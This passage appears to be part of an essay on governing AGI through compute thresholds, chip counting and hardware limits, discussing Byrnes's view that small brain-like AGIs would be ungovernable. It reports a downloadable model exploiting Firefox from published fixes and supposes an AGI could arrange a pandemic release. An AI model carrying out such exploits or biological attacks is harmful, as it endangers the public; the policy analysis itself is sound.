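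A brain-like AGI could fall below all of these thresholds. Twenty years of experience would take about 4 × 10^22 FLOP in the column version, 6 × 10^23 at Carlsmith's central figure and 4 × 10^24 in the minicolumn version. The European Commission can designate a model below its threshold as a systemic risk, but it would first have to know that the model was dangerous. A threshold low enough to cover the column version would also cover GPT-3, from 2020, and a huge number of harmless models since.

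Counting chips works better for large groups of racks than for single ones. A thousand racks draw as much power as about 160,000 American homes, so nobody could hide them for long. Ownership is also concentrated, with five cloud companies holding 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. A single rack is much harder to find because it draws only as much power as about 160 homes. If the five companies' share is still the same, everyone else owns the equivalent of about 64,000 racks.

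*Thoughts on Hardware limits to Prevent AGI?* suggests that a legal limit on hardware would have to be at least a thousand times lower than the dangerous level, because people could link many permitted machines. A thousandth of a GB300 rack is about one RTX 4090. If one rack were enough for an AGI, a limit with that margin would apply to gaming cards, and governments would have to remove millions of existing ones from people's homes. According to the essay, such a ban might simply create a black market.

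Byrnes is pessimistic about all such rules. If a gaming PC is enough, he expects AGI to be "abundant and ungovernable" unless governments resort to something like totalitarian surveillance. He doesn't think high training costs would help for long, because someone would sooner or later leak a trained system's parameters, and others could then adapt it to their own purposes with far less computation than the original training took. Leaks may not be quite as certain as he supposes, but a single leak would let others avoid the cost of the original training.

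Byrnes doubts that large companies and governments would use their more capable AGIs to protect everyone else from small ones. This is his answer to the objection that small AGIs wouldn't matter much, because an organisation with 10,000 racks should be able to outthink somebody with one. He accepts that bigger systems will be more capable, but says their owners might fail to coordinate or might not try, or attack might be easier than defence. He compares this with research that makes viruses more dangerous, which capable people and powerful institutions have so far failed to ban. He thinks a system at von Neumann's level could probably arrange the release of a new pandemic, even if a cleverer system existed elsewhere.

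Recent evidence from computer security gives him some support. In offline tests that Bogaart and colleagues describe, GLM 5.3, a model anyone can download, broke into six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It worked out the attacks from security fixes that had been published but hadn't yet reached users. Several companies had stronger models by then, but this didn't protect people who hadn't yet received the fixes. Browser makers can shorten that delay by sending out updates faster, but protecting everyone from a new virus takes much longer.
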